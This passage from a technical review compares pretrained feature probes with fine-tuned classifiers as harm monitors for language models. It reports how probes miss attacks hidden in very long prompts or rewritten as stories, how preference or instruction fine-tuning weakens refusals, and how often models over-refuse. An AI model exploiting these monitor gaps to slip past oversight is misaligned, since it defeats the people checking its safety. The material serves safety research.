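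Other ways of protecting the features helped too. On the unfamiliar half of Living-17, plain fine-tuning scored 77.7%. Giving the head a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network raised this to 80.4%, and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%, about the same as probing alone.

### From the linear model to transformers

The proof does not cover transformers, which are far from linear. Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the analysis with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. The NTK method treats changes in a network's outputs as proportional to changes in its weights, which is a fair approximation while the weights have changed only a little.

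Under that approximation, a kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a training step on example xᵢ affects the features of another input x. If g(x) stands for the features, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes them by

g_after(x) − g_before(x) = η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, with a row of weights for each class. The vector δᵢ is the correct label minus the model's initial predicted probabilities.

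In the linear model, the kernel is x·xᵢ, so inputs at right angles to the training data keep their features, as before. In a transformer, the kernel between two texts can be nonzero even when they look unrelated. Training on one kind of text can therefore change the features of another, by an amount that depends on how similarly the network responds to the two.

The formula shows two reasons why LP-FT moves features less. The first is that probing shrinks the prediction error δᵢ before fine-tuning starts. With two classes, an untrained head gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so δᵢ is about (0.5, −0.5). If probing raises the probability of the correct class to 0.9, δᵢ shrinks to (0.1, −0.1), and the same step moves the features a fifth as far.

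The second reason, which was new, is the size of the head. The head V₀ both passes the error back to the features and turns the altered features into outputs, so the feature changes grow in proportion to its size, while the output changes they produce grow with its square. If the head doubles in size, the same step moves the features twice as far and the outputs, through the features, four times as far. A quarter of that step is then enough to produce the original change in outputs, and it moves the features half as far as with the smaller head. The benefit therefore depends on using a lower learning rate, which is usual in the second stage of LP-FT.

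Probing makes the head much larger. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as a mostly correct head grows, and because the features are frozen, only the head can change to reduce it. In a sentiment classifier that Tomihari and Sato built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, probing increased the norm of the head from 0.95 to 120, while fine-tuning alone left it at 0.95. The features then moved by 2.3 when fine-tuning followed probing (LP-FT), compared with 19.4 under fine-tuning alone. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the heads before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, even if the head was random.

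A large head also makes a model overconfident. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest gap between the LP-FT model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points. Dividing all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, cut the gap to 14 points.

### LoRA

Because LoRA's corrections are small, one might hope that it would leave the features largely intact. The analysis gives little support for that. For the linear model, Tomihari and Sato show that the part of the kernel that works through the features is nearly the same for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, apart from a constant factor:

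F_LoRA ≈ σ²r · F_fine-tuning

Here r is the rank of the correction, and σ² is the variance of the random numbers that initially fill one of its two matrices. That matrix acts as a random projection of the inputs, which roughly preserves the angles between them. LoRA would then change the features in the same pattern as full fine-tuning, though the changes could be larger or smaller.

Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where ε is now the permitted error. This bound is negative for every ε when r is below 38, so the guarantee is uninformative at the rank of 8 that they used. The case for ranks that small therefore rests on their measurements. In RoBERTa, the LoRA and fine-tuning kernels had similarly shaped spectra, as expected if the kernels differ only by a factor.

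### Limits of the kernel account

The formula describes a single step of gradient descent, a limitation that Tomihari and Sato acknowledge. Another limitation matters more for a gap between probes and behavior. A kernel analysis can estimate how far features move, but its assumptions rule out any lasting difference between what a probe can read at the last layer and what the network outputs. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a last-layer probe and the network have the same accuracy when the kernel approximation holds throughout training, but their accuracies can differ once the network learns new features.

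*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes a small nonlinear network that learned m features in pretraining and needs one more for the fine-tuning task. The head learns infinitely faster than the features, so it is always the best possible one for the current features. The unused part of the network, which starts with tiny weights, then learns the missing feature while the other m stay intact. The number of training examples needed grows with the size of the input and does not depend on m.

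LP-FT does not reach zero test error in this setting. Its head is fitted before the new feature exists, so it compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights. The second stage therefore starts from a head that is optimal for the frozen features but wrong for the finished task. Updating the head throughout training avoids this. The proof is heavily idealized, assuming orthogonal features, random Gaussian inputs and an infinite ratio of learning speeds. Still, it identifies a case where probing first is not enough, which the original theory excludes by assuming good features.

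### Do the predictions hold for text?

Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa to classify Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral and then tested it on three other sentiment collections. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
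| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Fine-tuning beat probing on all three unfamiliar datasets, by almost 16 points on SST-5, so the central finding of the image experiments did not replicate. LP-FT did slightly better than fine-tuning on two of the three, but its average lead of 0.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

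The LoRA results fit the theory less well, because preserving the pretrained features evidently did not help. With probing first, the features on the three unfamiliar collections moved at most about a third as much as with LoRA alone, but accuracy fell on all three, by more than 6 points on SemEval.

These results are consistent with the theory if RoBERTa's features were not good enough for these tasks. Even on Amazon reviews, a probe on the frozen features reached only 83% accuracy. On the test of whether one sentence follows from another, probing scored 58%, barely above chance, and fine-tuning scored 75%. The theorem gives no reason to prefer probing if no head on the frozen features works well. This defense is fair, but it means that whether probing beats fine-tuning depends mainly on the quality of the features, and the image experiments provide little evidence of how good a modern language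 model's features are for a given task.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied that question in eleven open-weight language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation the models already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fully fine-tuned the models on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and then asked about other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

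Across 70 relations, the best predictor of success was how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the relation, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the places were in pretraining text. The fine-tuned models' wrong labels tended to correspond to one of the probe's top answers. A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still fail to build on it if the fact is not linearly readable.

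This supports the idea that good features carry over to fine-tuned behavior, but it doesn't test distortion. The held-out places came from the same relation as the training places, so the shift was small. Mehri and Schütze also had no reason to ask whether a frozen probe would have done better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar inputs.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) came closer to testing distortion, but in a much more artificial setting. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. All the models then learned to compute angles from examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities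 from both groups.

The models' pretraining losses differed by no more than 5%, yet their test accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to this variation, since the median model scored 89% and models that failed to generalize fitted the task as well as those that succeeded. Models whose weights changed less tended to generalize better, as feature-distortion theory predicts, but the correlation is modest (−0.40) and could arise simply because models with good features need to change less.

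To separate these possibilities, Yang and Park intervened on the features. They trained two of the poor models to match a good model's internal states on ordinary pretraining text, then continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' accuracy on the mixed cities rose from about the lowest of any model to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead did not improve accuracy, even though it made the models' predictions more alike. Matching internal states also improved generalization in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only when they matched the deep layers.

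They also limited how fast the features could change during fine-tuning. Models with good features still learned the new task and generalized, but those with poor features failed to learn it even on familiar inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning had let them succeed on those inputs by changing their features. Protecting features is therefore worthwhile only when they already contain what the task needs, and high training accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning can't show whether they do.

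## Probes and fine-tuned models compared on harmful inputs

According to feature-distortion theory, if a language model's pretrained features already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and later requests differ greatly from the training examples, a classifier on the frozen features should make fewer errors than a fully fine-tuned model.

Testing whether fine-tuning distorts features requires two classifiers that start from the same network and learn from the same labeled examples, so that they differ only in whether training can change the features. Most published comparisons instead match a probe against either the refusals of the model it reads or a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned to label requests as safe or unsafe. These comparisons can show that a probe is useful, but they can't show that fine-tuning distorted any features, because the two systems learned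 from different data and often started from different networks.

### Probes against refusals and guard models

In the versions of Cao and colleagues' chat models that refused less after retraining, the frozen probe at the request's last token typically kept all of its original separation d′ (the median was 103%). This resembles the predicted result, but the probe and the refusals were never trained on the same task with the same examples. The models had learned to refuse much earlier, from their developers' data, and the retraining data carried no harm labels.

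Zhao and colleagues compared their probe-like detector, Latent Guard, with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta fine-tuned to flag harmful requests. Latent Guard flags a request if the chat model's hidden state at the request's last token is closer to its states for harmful requests it refused than to its states for harmless requests it accepted. The test prompts included jailbreaks that had worked on the chat models and plain requests that the models had wrongly accepted or refused.

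Latent Guard roughly matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across the jailbreak methods. Its advantage was especially large on harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, where the version built on Qwen2 identified 75% and Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%.

This comparison tests Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts, but the two detectors use different networks, learned from different examples and define harm differently. All the persuasion prompts are harmful, so the two percentages don't measure false alarms. Latent Guard's result is more impressive because all the prompts had already got past Qwen2's refusals. But Llama Guard 3 could have missed prompts because of its training data, network or threshold, without any distortion.

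### Probes that learn the wrong distinction

A probe trained on frozen features can still rely on the wrong ones. In *False Sense of Security* (2025; Findings of ACL, July 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to separate one collection of harmful prompts from Alpaca's everyday instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on two new harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B went from 99.4% to 0.4%.

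An accuracy near zero is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe was tracking something other than harm. The harmful training examples in that case came from ForbiddenQuestions, which consists of questions, while AdvBench and most of Alpaca consist of commands. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from commands would classify nearly all of AdvBench as harmless.

To test for such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

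The models did much better than the probes when asked whether a prompt was safe. Three of them correctly labeled at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The failure therefore came from what the probes had learned to detect.

This result is consistent with feature-distortion theory. The theory's linear model has few features and many independent examples, so the training data usually determine the head. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had 4,096 features and at most 800 training prompts, so many different heads fitted those prompts perfectly, including some that relied on phrasing. In that situation, good features aren't enough to ensure a good head. A fully fine-tuned model might have learned the same shortcut from the same prompts, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one, so we can't tell from their study which method would have failed less.

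Better training prompts remove part of the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained its probes on XSTest itself, where harmful prompts use the same alarming words as the harmless ones. On types of prompt left out of the training data, probes on four pretrained models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

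On OR-Bench, a collection by other authors, the probes' scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so nearly all their false alarms came from benign prompts that sounded harmful. At a threshold where they caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

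False alarms are not limited to frozen features, because chat models trained to refuse also reject harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, linked these refusals to a small set of attention heads that connect the harmless object of a request with refusal.

### Reusing a probe after the model has changed

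Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe fitted on a pretrained model still works on models trained from it. Each of the four pretrained models had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. In each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and found that the further training had rotated it by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the original probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 when applied to the successors.

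A probe can still work after a rotation because its score, w·h + b, depends only on the part of the state that lies along w. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts formed two equally round clouds, and the line between their centers turned by an angle θ away from w. The probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 87% for a turn of 30 degrees. In the reasoning models, cos θ was 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

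The features of XSTest prompts clearly moved, although the reasoning examples were not harm-classification data and the simplest version of the theory predicts almost no change. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the change was not specific to harm. The old probes could still rank prompts, but at the original threshold they flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but benign OR-Bench prompts in the reasoning models, up from 29% to 42% in the pretrained ones.

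This is good evidence that an auditor can reuse a probe across these model families after recalibrating it. It doesn't show whether a frozen probe beats fine-tuning, because Tsatsos trained no fine-tuned harm classifier for comparison.

### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes under the kinds of shifts in input that a deployed system meets. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with Gemini models that were given written instructions for the task but no fine-tuning. The training data included only short prompts and conversations, but some test prompts buried the request in up to about a million tokens of code.

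| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
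| Nonlinear probe with short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The linear probe's performance collapses because it averages scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores +5 and each of the 899,800 surrounding tokens scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. A moving average, which weights recent tokens most heavily, would rise to nearly 5 during the attack. Both linear probes in the table use the same fitted weights, so the token scores already contained the information needed to detect the attack. But taking the moving average's highest value over a long prompt gives harmless passages many chances to trigger a false alarm.

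The nonlinear probe runs a small neural network on each token, computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed fewer long attacks than Gemini but more of the attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story (42.5% versus 20.7%). On an overall error score that penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Gemini had 2.0% and the probe 2.6%.

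The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's output was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error was also lower, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

No competitor was fine-tuned for the task, so these results don't directly test distortion. They do show that a linear probe can fail under a large shift because of how it combines scores from different tokens, a factor the theory leaves out.

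### Probes and fine-tuned classifiers trained on the same data

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic have come closest to making the comparison needed to test the theory. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. Other models had disguised the prompts with jailbreak templates, ciphers and different languages. The researchers trained linear probes on a large Claude 3 model and fine-tuned either the whole model or only its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. They also fine-tuned four smaller models.

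The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 biological questions, some in disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break other classifiers. The score averages detection over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving low rates extra weight. Costs in this table are illustrative, because the true figures are confidential:

| Classifier | Extra computation, as a share of the large model's | Detection on the test prompts |
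|---|---|---|
| Full copy, fine-tuned | 100% | Highest |
| Last layer retrained | about 4% | Slightly below the full copy, similar to a separate model costing 25% |
| Linear probe after an appended question about harm | 3% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | About the same as the probe with the question |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |

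Full fine-tuning beat every probe on partly unfamiliar prompts. The probe with the appended question is the most direct comparison, because the fully fine-tuned model received the same question and had to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not". Partly retrained models did not clearly improve when more than one layer was retrained, and all of them scored slightly below the fully fine-tuned model.

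On familiar data, the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that matched them on the test prompts, which does fit the theory. Keeping most layers frozen evidently hurt performance more on familiar prompts than on new ones, so the advantage of full fine-tuning was smaller on new prompts but did not reverse. The comparison is loose because performance was measured by loss on the familiar data and by ranking on the test prompts.

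The second Anthropic study made the probe stronger. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined the states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and scored the conversation token by token as the model wrote its answer. Each training conversation had a single label, which creates a difficulty. If a harmful conversation begins innocently, ordinary training penalizes the probe for calling its opening harmless. They therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at token t, and weighted each token's loss by

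wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

With τ = 1, the value they used, a passage scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. Calling the innocent opening harmless therefore adds little to the probe's training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still adds a lot.

They compared this probe with classifiers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and from an internal model about a third its size. Each classifier's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attack conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

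The probe and the fine-tuned classifiers used training data from the same source, though the probe needed only about a quarter of it. The probe ran on Claude Sonnet 4, while the classifiers were fine-tuned from smaller models. A frozen probe on a strong model can rival a fine-tuned weaker model, but the larger model's better features could explain that without any distortion in the smaller one.

Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. By the study's estimate for Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The errors of the probe and the Haiku classifier overlapped less than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than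 using either alone.

Anthropic's production design combines a probe with a fine-tuned model. The probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. In a month's trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for its first such system. Roughly 1,700 hours of attempted attacks revealed one serious weakness.

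### Who wins under which shift

| Shift | Comparison | Better performer | What the two sides share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmless tasks | Frozen probe and the model's refusals | Probe, where refusals weakened | Network |
| Persuasive rewording | Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 | Latent Guard on Qwen2 | Test prompts only |
| New collections of harmful prompts | Probe trained on up to 800 prompts and the model's answer when asked | The model's answer | Network |
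| Short to very long prompts | Averaging linear probe and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini | Network |
| Short to very long prompts | Nonlinear windowed probe and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe misses fewer attacks, Gemini raises fewer false alarms | Network |
| New attack conversations | Probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, narrowly | Source of training data |
| New disguises and attacks | Linear probe and a fully fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned copy | Network and training data |

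Only the last row tests the prediction directly, and there it fails. But the theory gives only weak reasons to expect a probe to beat a fine-tuned model in that comparison. Fine-tuning should distort features severely when it starts with a poorly aligned head. The fine-tuned Claude model kept its existing head, which was already somewhat suited to predicting the words "harmful" and "not", so its features may not have had to change much. Many of the test disguises also resembled those in the training data. The linear probe performed like a much smaller model, so the frozen features, read linearly at one layer, may not have been good enough for the prediction to apply.

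For harm detection, the prediction failed in the test closest to the theory's conditions. It remains untested under the conditions themselves, which are good features, a new head and a large distribution shift. Probes succeed in deployed systems because they take little compute and make different errors from fine-tuned classifiers, so their success doesn't show whether the prediction holds under those conditions.

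## What fine-tuning changes inside a chat model and what it leaves

Feature-distortion theory describes a network adapted once to a new task. A chat model is usually adapted more than once, first by its developer and then perhaps by a customer who trains it on medical questions or company documents. Researchers have measured the harm signal before and after both steps.

### What safety training adds

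One long-standing view is that safety training is shallow and changes little beyond how an answer begins. According to Cao and colleagues, Jain and co-workers found in 2024 that safety fine-tuning makes small changes that send unsafe inputs down a different path through the model. A year later, Qi, Panda and co-workers argued that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. If this view is right, a pretrained model should already represent harm, and safety training should mainly attach a refusal to that representation.

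Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with the chat models built from them. For each attention and MLP step, they fitted a linear probe to the vector that the step adds to the residual stream. They also measured how far the step tilts the model toward refusing, using a score for any internal state h:

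E(h) = log Σ exp zᵣ(h) − log Σ exp z_c(h)

Here z(h) contains the scores the model's output head would give each token if applied directly to h. The first sum runs over tokens typical of refusals and the second over tokens typical of compliance. A step's contribution is E after the step minus E before it. Its harm-selective contribution is its average contribution on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. For example, an MLP that raised E by an average of 0.6 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones would have a harm-selective contribution of 0.5.

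Post-training did not systematically make harm easier to read from either kind of step. But the MLPs' total harm-selective contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs, while that of attention grew in 12. It also became more focused:

| Measure | Pretrained | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| MLP contributions in the last quarter of layers (median share) | 23% | 64% |
| MLP preference for refusal words over matched sets of other words (1 = none) | 1.10 | 4.20 |
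| The same for attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| MLP contributions against refusal, relative to those for it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| The same for attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |

Weng and colleagues read the chat models at the end of the chat template but the pretrained models at the end of a plain input, which weakens the comparison. When they gave six pairs of models the same input and read both at the same position, the MLPs' contribution still grew, though its spread over the layers varied.

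Weng and colleagues also disturbed attention in earlier layers, which changed the model's final tilt toward refusal. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change, so some of attention's effect on refusal passes through the MLPs. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports something different, that MLPs push toward refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts. That paper measured alignment with a refusal direction, whereas Weng and colleagues measured the effect on refusal words, and the two measures need not agree.

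In six reasoning models, harm stayed readable throughout the written reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until just before the final answer, when their median contribution rose to 16.8. It was 13.9 at the same point when the models answered without reasoning.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested pretrained models. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three pretrained models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models built from them. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.834 to 0.846. Pretraining therefore supplies nearly all of the separation, but much of it comes from ordinary differences in vocabulary.

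### What each stage contributes

The developers of OLMo publish copies of the model saved at many points during training, so researchers can follow the harm signal from the start. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions at 39 of these checkpoints for OLMo 3 7B. The directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing, so a direction can evidently reach that score from telltale words alone.

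When another model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores dropped to between about 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the rewritten prompts then rose unevenly during training and settled at high values after post-training. Some of the final signal therefore generalizes beyond particular words.

The direction itself rotated most between the end of pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning, then changed little through preference training and the final stage. This agrees with the rotation Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-3's directions for moral content.

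Maruyama and Pace also added their directions to the internal states of the finished chat model. Directions from later pretraining checkpoints changed its refusal rate modestly, and directions from any post-training checkpoint changed it much more. Post-training may tie the harm direction to refusal, but directions from late checkpoints would steer the finished model better even without such a tie, because they match its rotated states more closely. Pushing the states toward harm sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing them away from harm lowered refusals only a little, which suggests that refusal also has other triggers.

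### Compliance that appears after preference training

A training stage that barely rotates the harm direction can still change which requests a model refuses. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, documents a case in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the request on its own but complied when the user added a formatting constraint such as "no more than 50 words". The same pattern appeared across 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 answers to each, and was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

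This looks like a conflict between two things that training rewards. Wei and co-workers proposed in 2023 that such competing objectives can cause jailbreaks, and Qi, Zeng and co-workers later suggested that tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is one reason harmless training data weaken refusals. A model can satisfy a formatting constraint only by answering, so training it to follow instructions could make it more likely to comply.

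Goodfire traced the change to the training data. The researchers averaged the difference between the internal states for compliant and refusing answers to such prompts, then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The requests often included detailed instructions on tone and format, and several were for crude comic fiction or mockery of a public figure.

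Repeating the preference training without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs gave a 78% reduction, and removing all data from four of the 20 models that had generated the training answers gave an 84% reduction.

The simplest explanation is that some of the data directly rewarded compliance with harmful requests. If a general pressure to follow instructions were the main cause, removing the 30,000 pairs would probably have lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, but it did not. Competing objectives may still have contributed earlier, if the compliant answers were preferred because they met the formatting instructions. Goodfire did not test whether the model still registered the harm when the constraint was present, so the case shows that the model refused in fewer situations, but not necessarily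 that it recognized the harm and complied anyway.

### 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues studied what happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished chat model on harmless data. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets, three times each with different random seeds, which gave 105 models. A mixture-of-experts model, also fine-tuned with LoRA, added 15. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three datasets, which added another 18.

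Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The type of data made a large difference. The seven main models had 21 LoRA runs on each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly (another collection of everyday instructions) in 18, and Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) in 15. Math word problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusal. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on math problems.

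This pattern fits the idea that pressure to be helpful competes with acting on detected harm, since training on everyday instructions rewards a model for starting to help with whatever it receives. But nobody designed the datasets to differ only in that respect, and the exception shows that the type of data does not fully determine the result.

To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues applied each original model's frozen probes to its fine-tuned versions, both at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They report

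retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

so that 1 means the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models and the AUROC never fell below 0.9987. This includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

Median retention at the template's last token was 0.87 where refusal held and 0.38 where it weakened. In the weakened group, a monitor that kept its original threshold would miss a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

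The loss has two parts. In the weakened group, the median distance between the average harmful and harmless scores fell to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the measured 0.38. Both changes happened because the scores of harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, some much further than others, while the scores of harmless requests did not move.

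Across all the models, retention at the template's last token was lower where harmful compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87. At the request's last token, the correlation was only 0.16. Even so, retention can't be used to compare one model family with another. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation in versions whose compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, while some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance rose by at most 8 points.

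### Which requests get through

The same relation holds between requests within one model. On the bank-robbery example's scale of 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median reading of 0.39 at the template's last token, while those it still refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests remained at 0.95.

The effect of Alpaca training on Llama-3.1-8B varied across three requests. At the template's last token, the reading for a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The reading for a request about stealing personal information stayed at about 1, and the model refused. The reading for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a warning instead of its stock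 refusal. At the request's last token, all three readings rose slightly.

Most of the requests that the fine-tuned models answered had not been borderline cases for the original model. The original model's readings at the template's last token barely predicted which requests the fine-tuned models would answer (AUROC of 0.45 to 0.68), while the fine-tuned models' own readings predicted this much better (0.70 to 0.96).

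### Checks on the probe

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other probes and other requests. These are the median retentions:

| Readout | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Newly fitted linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
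| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| XSTest, with similar wording in both groups | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control: is the request long? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Fitting a new linear probe at the template's last token raises retention from 0.38 to 0.67. Fine-tuning has therefore partly rearranged the information there, so the old probe no longer reads it well. The new probe does not recover the rest of the loss.

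The length control shows that fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. Request length has nothing to do with harm, yet a frozen probe for it also lost separation there, even in models that still refused. The harm probe followed refusal more closely. It held up better than the length probe where refusal survived (0.87 against 0.72) and worse where refusal weakened (0.38 against 0.58).

The results on requests from other sources are the most important qualification, because differences between collections inflate the scores in the main test. The probe was weaker on these unfamiliar requests even in the original models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 at best. At its original threshold, the probe at the request's last token caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones. After fine-tuning, the probe lost another 16% of its separation in the models whose refusal weakened. A probe can still detect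 harm in the request after harmless fine-tuning, but the signal stays intact only for requests like those the probe was trained on.

### Whether the drift causes the compliance

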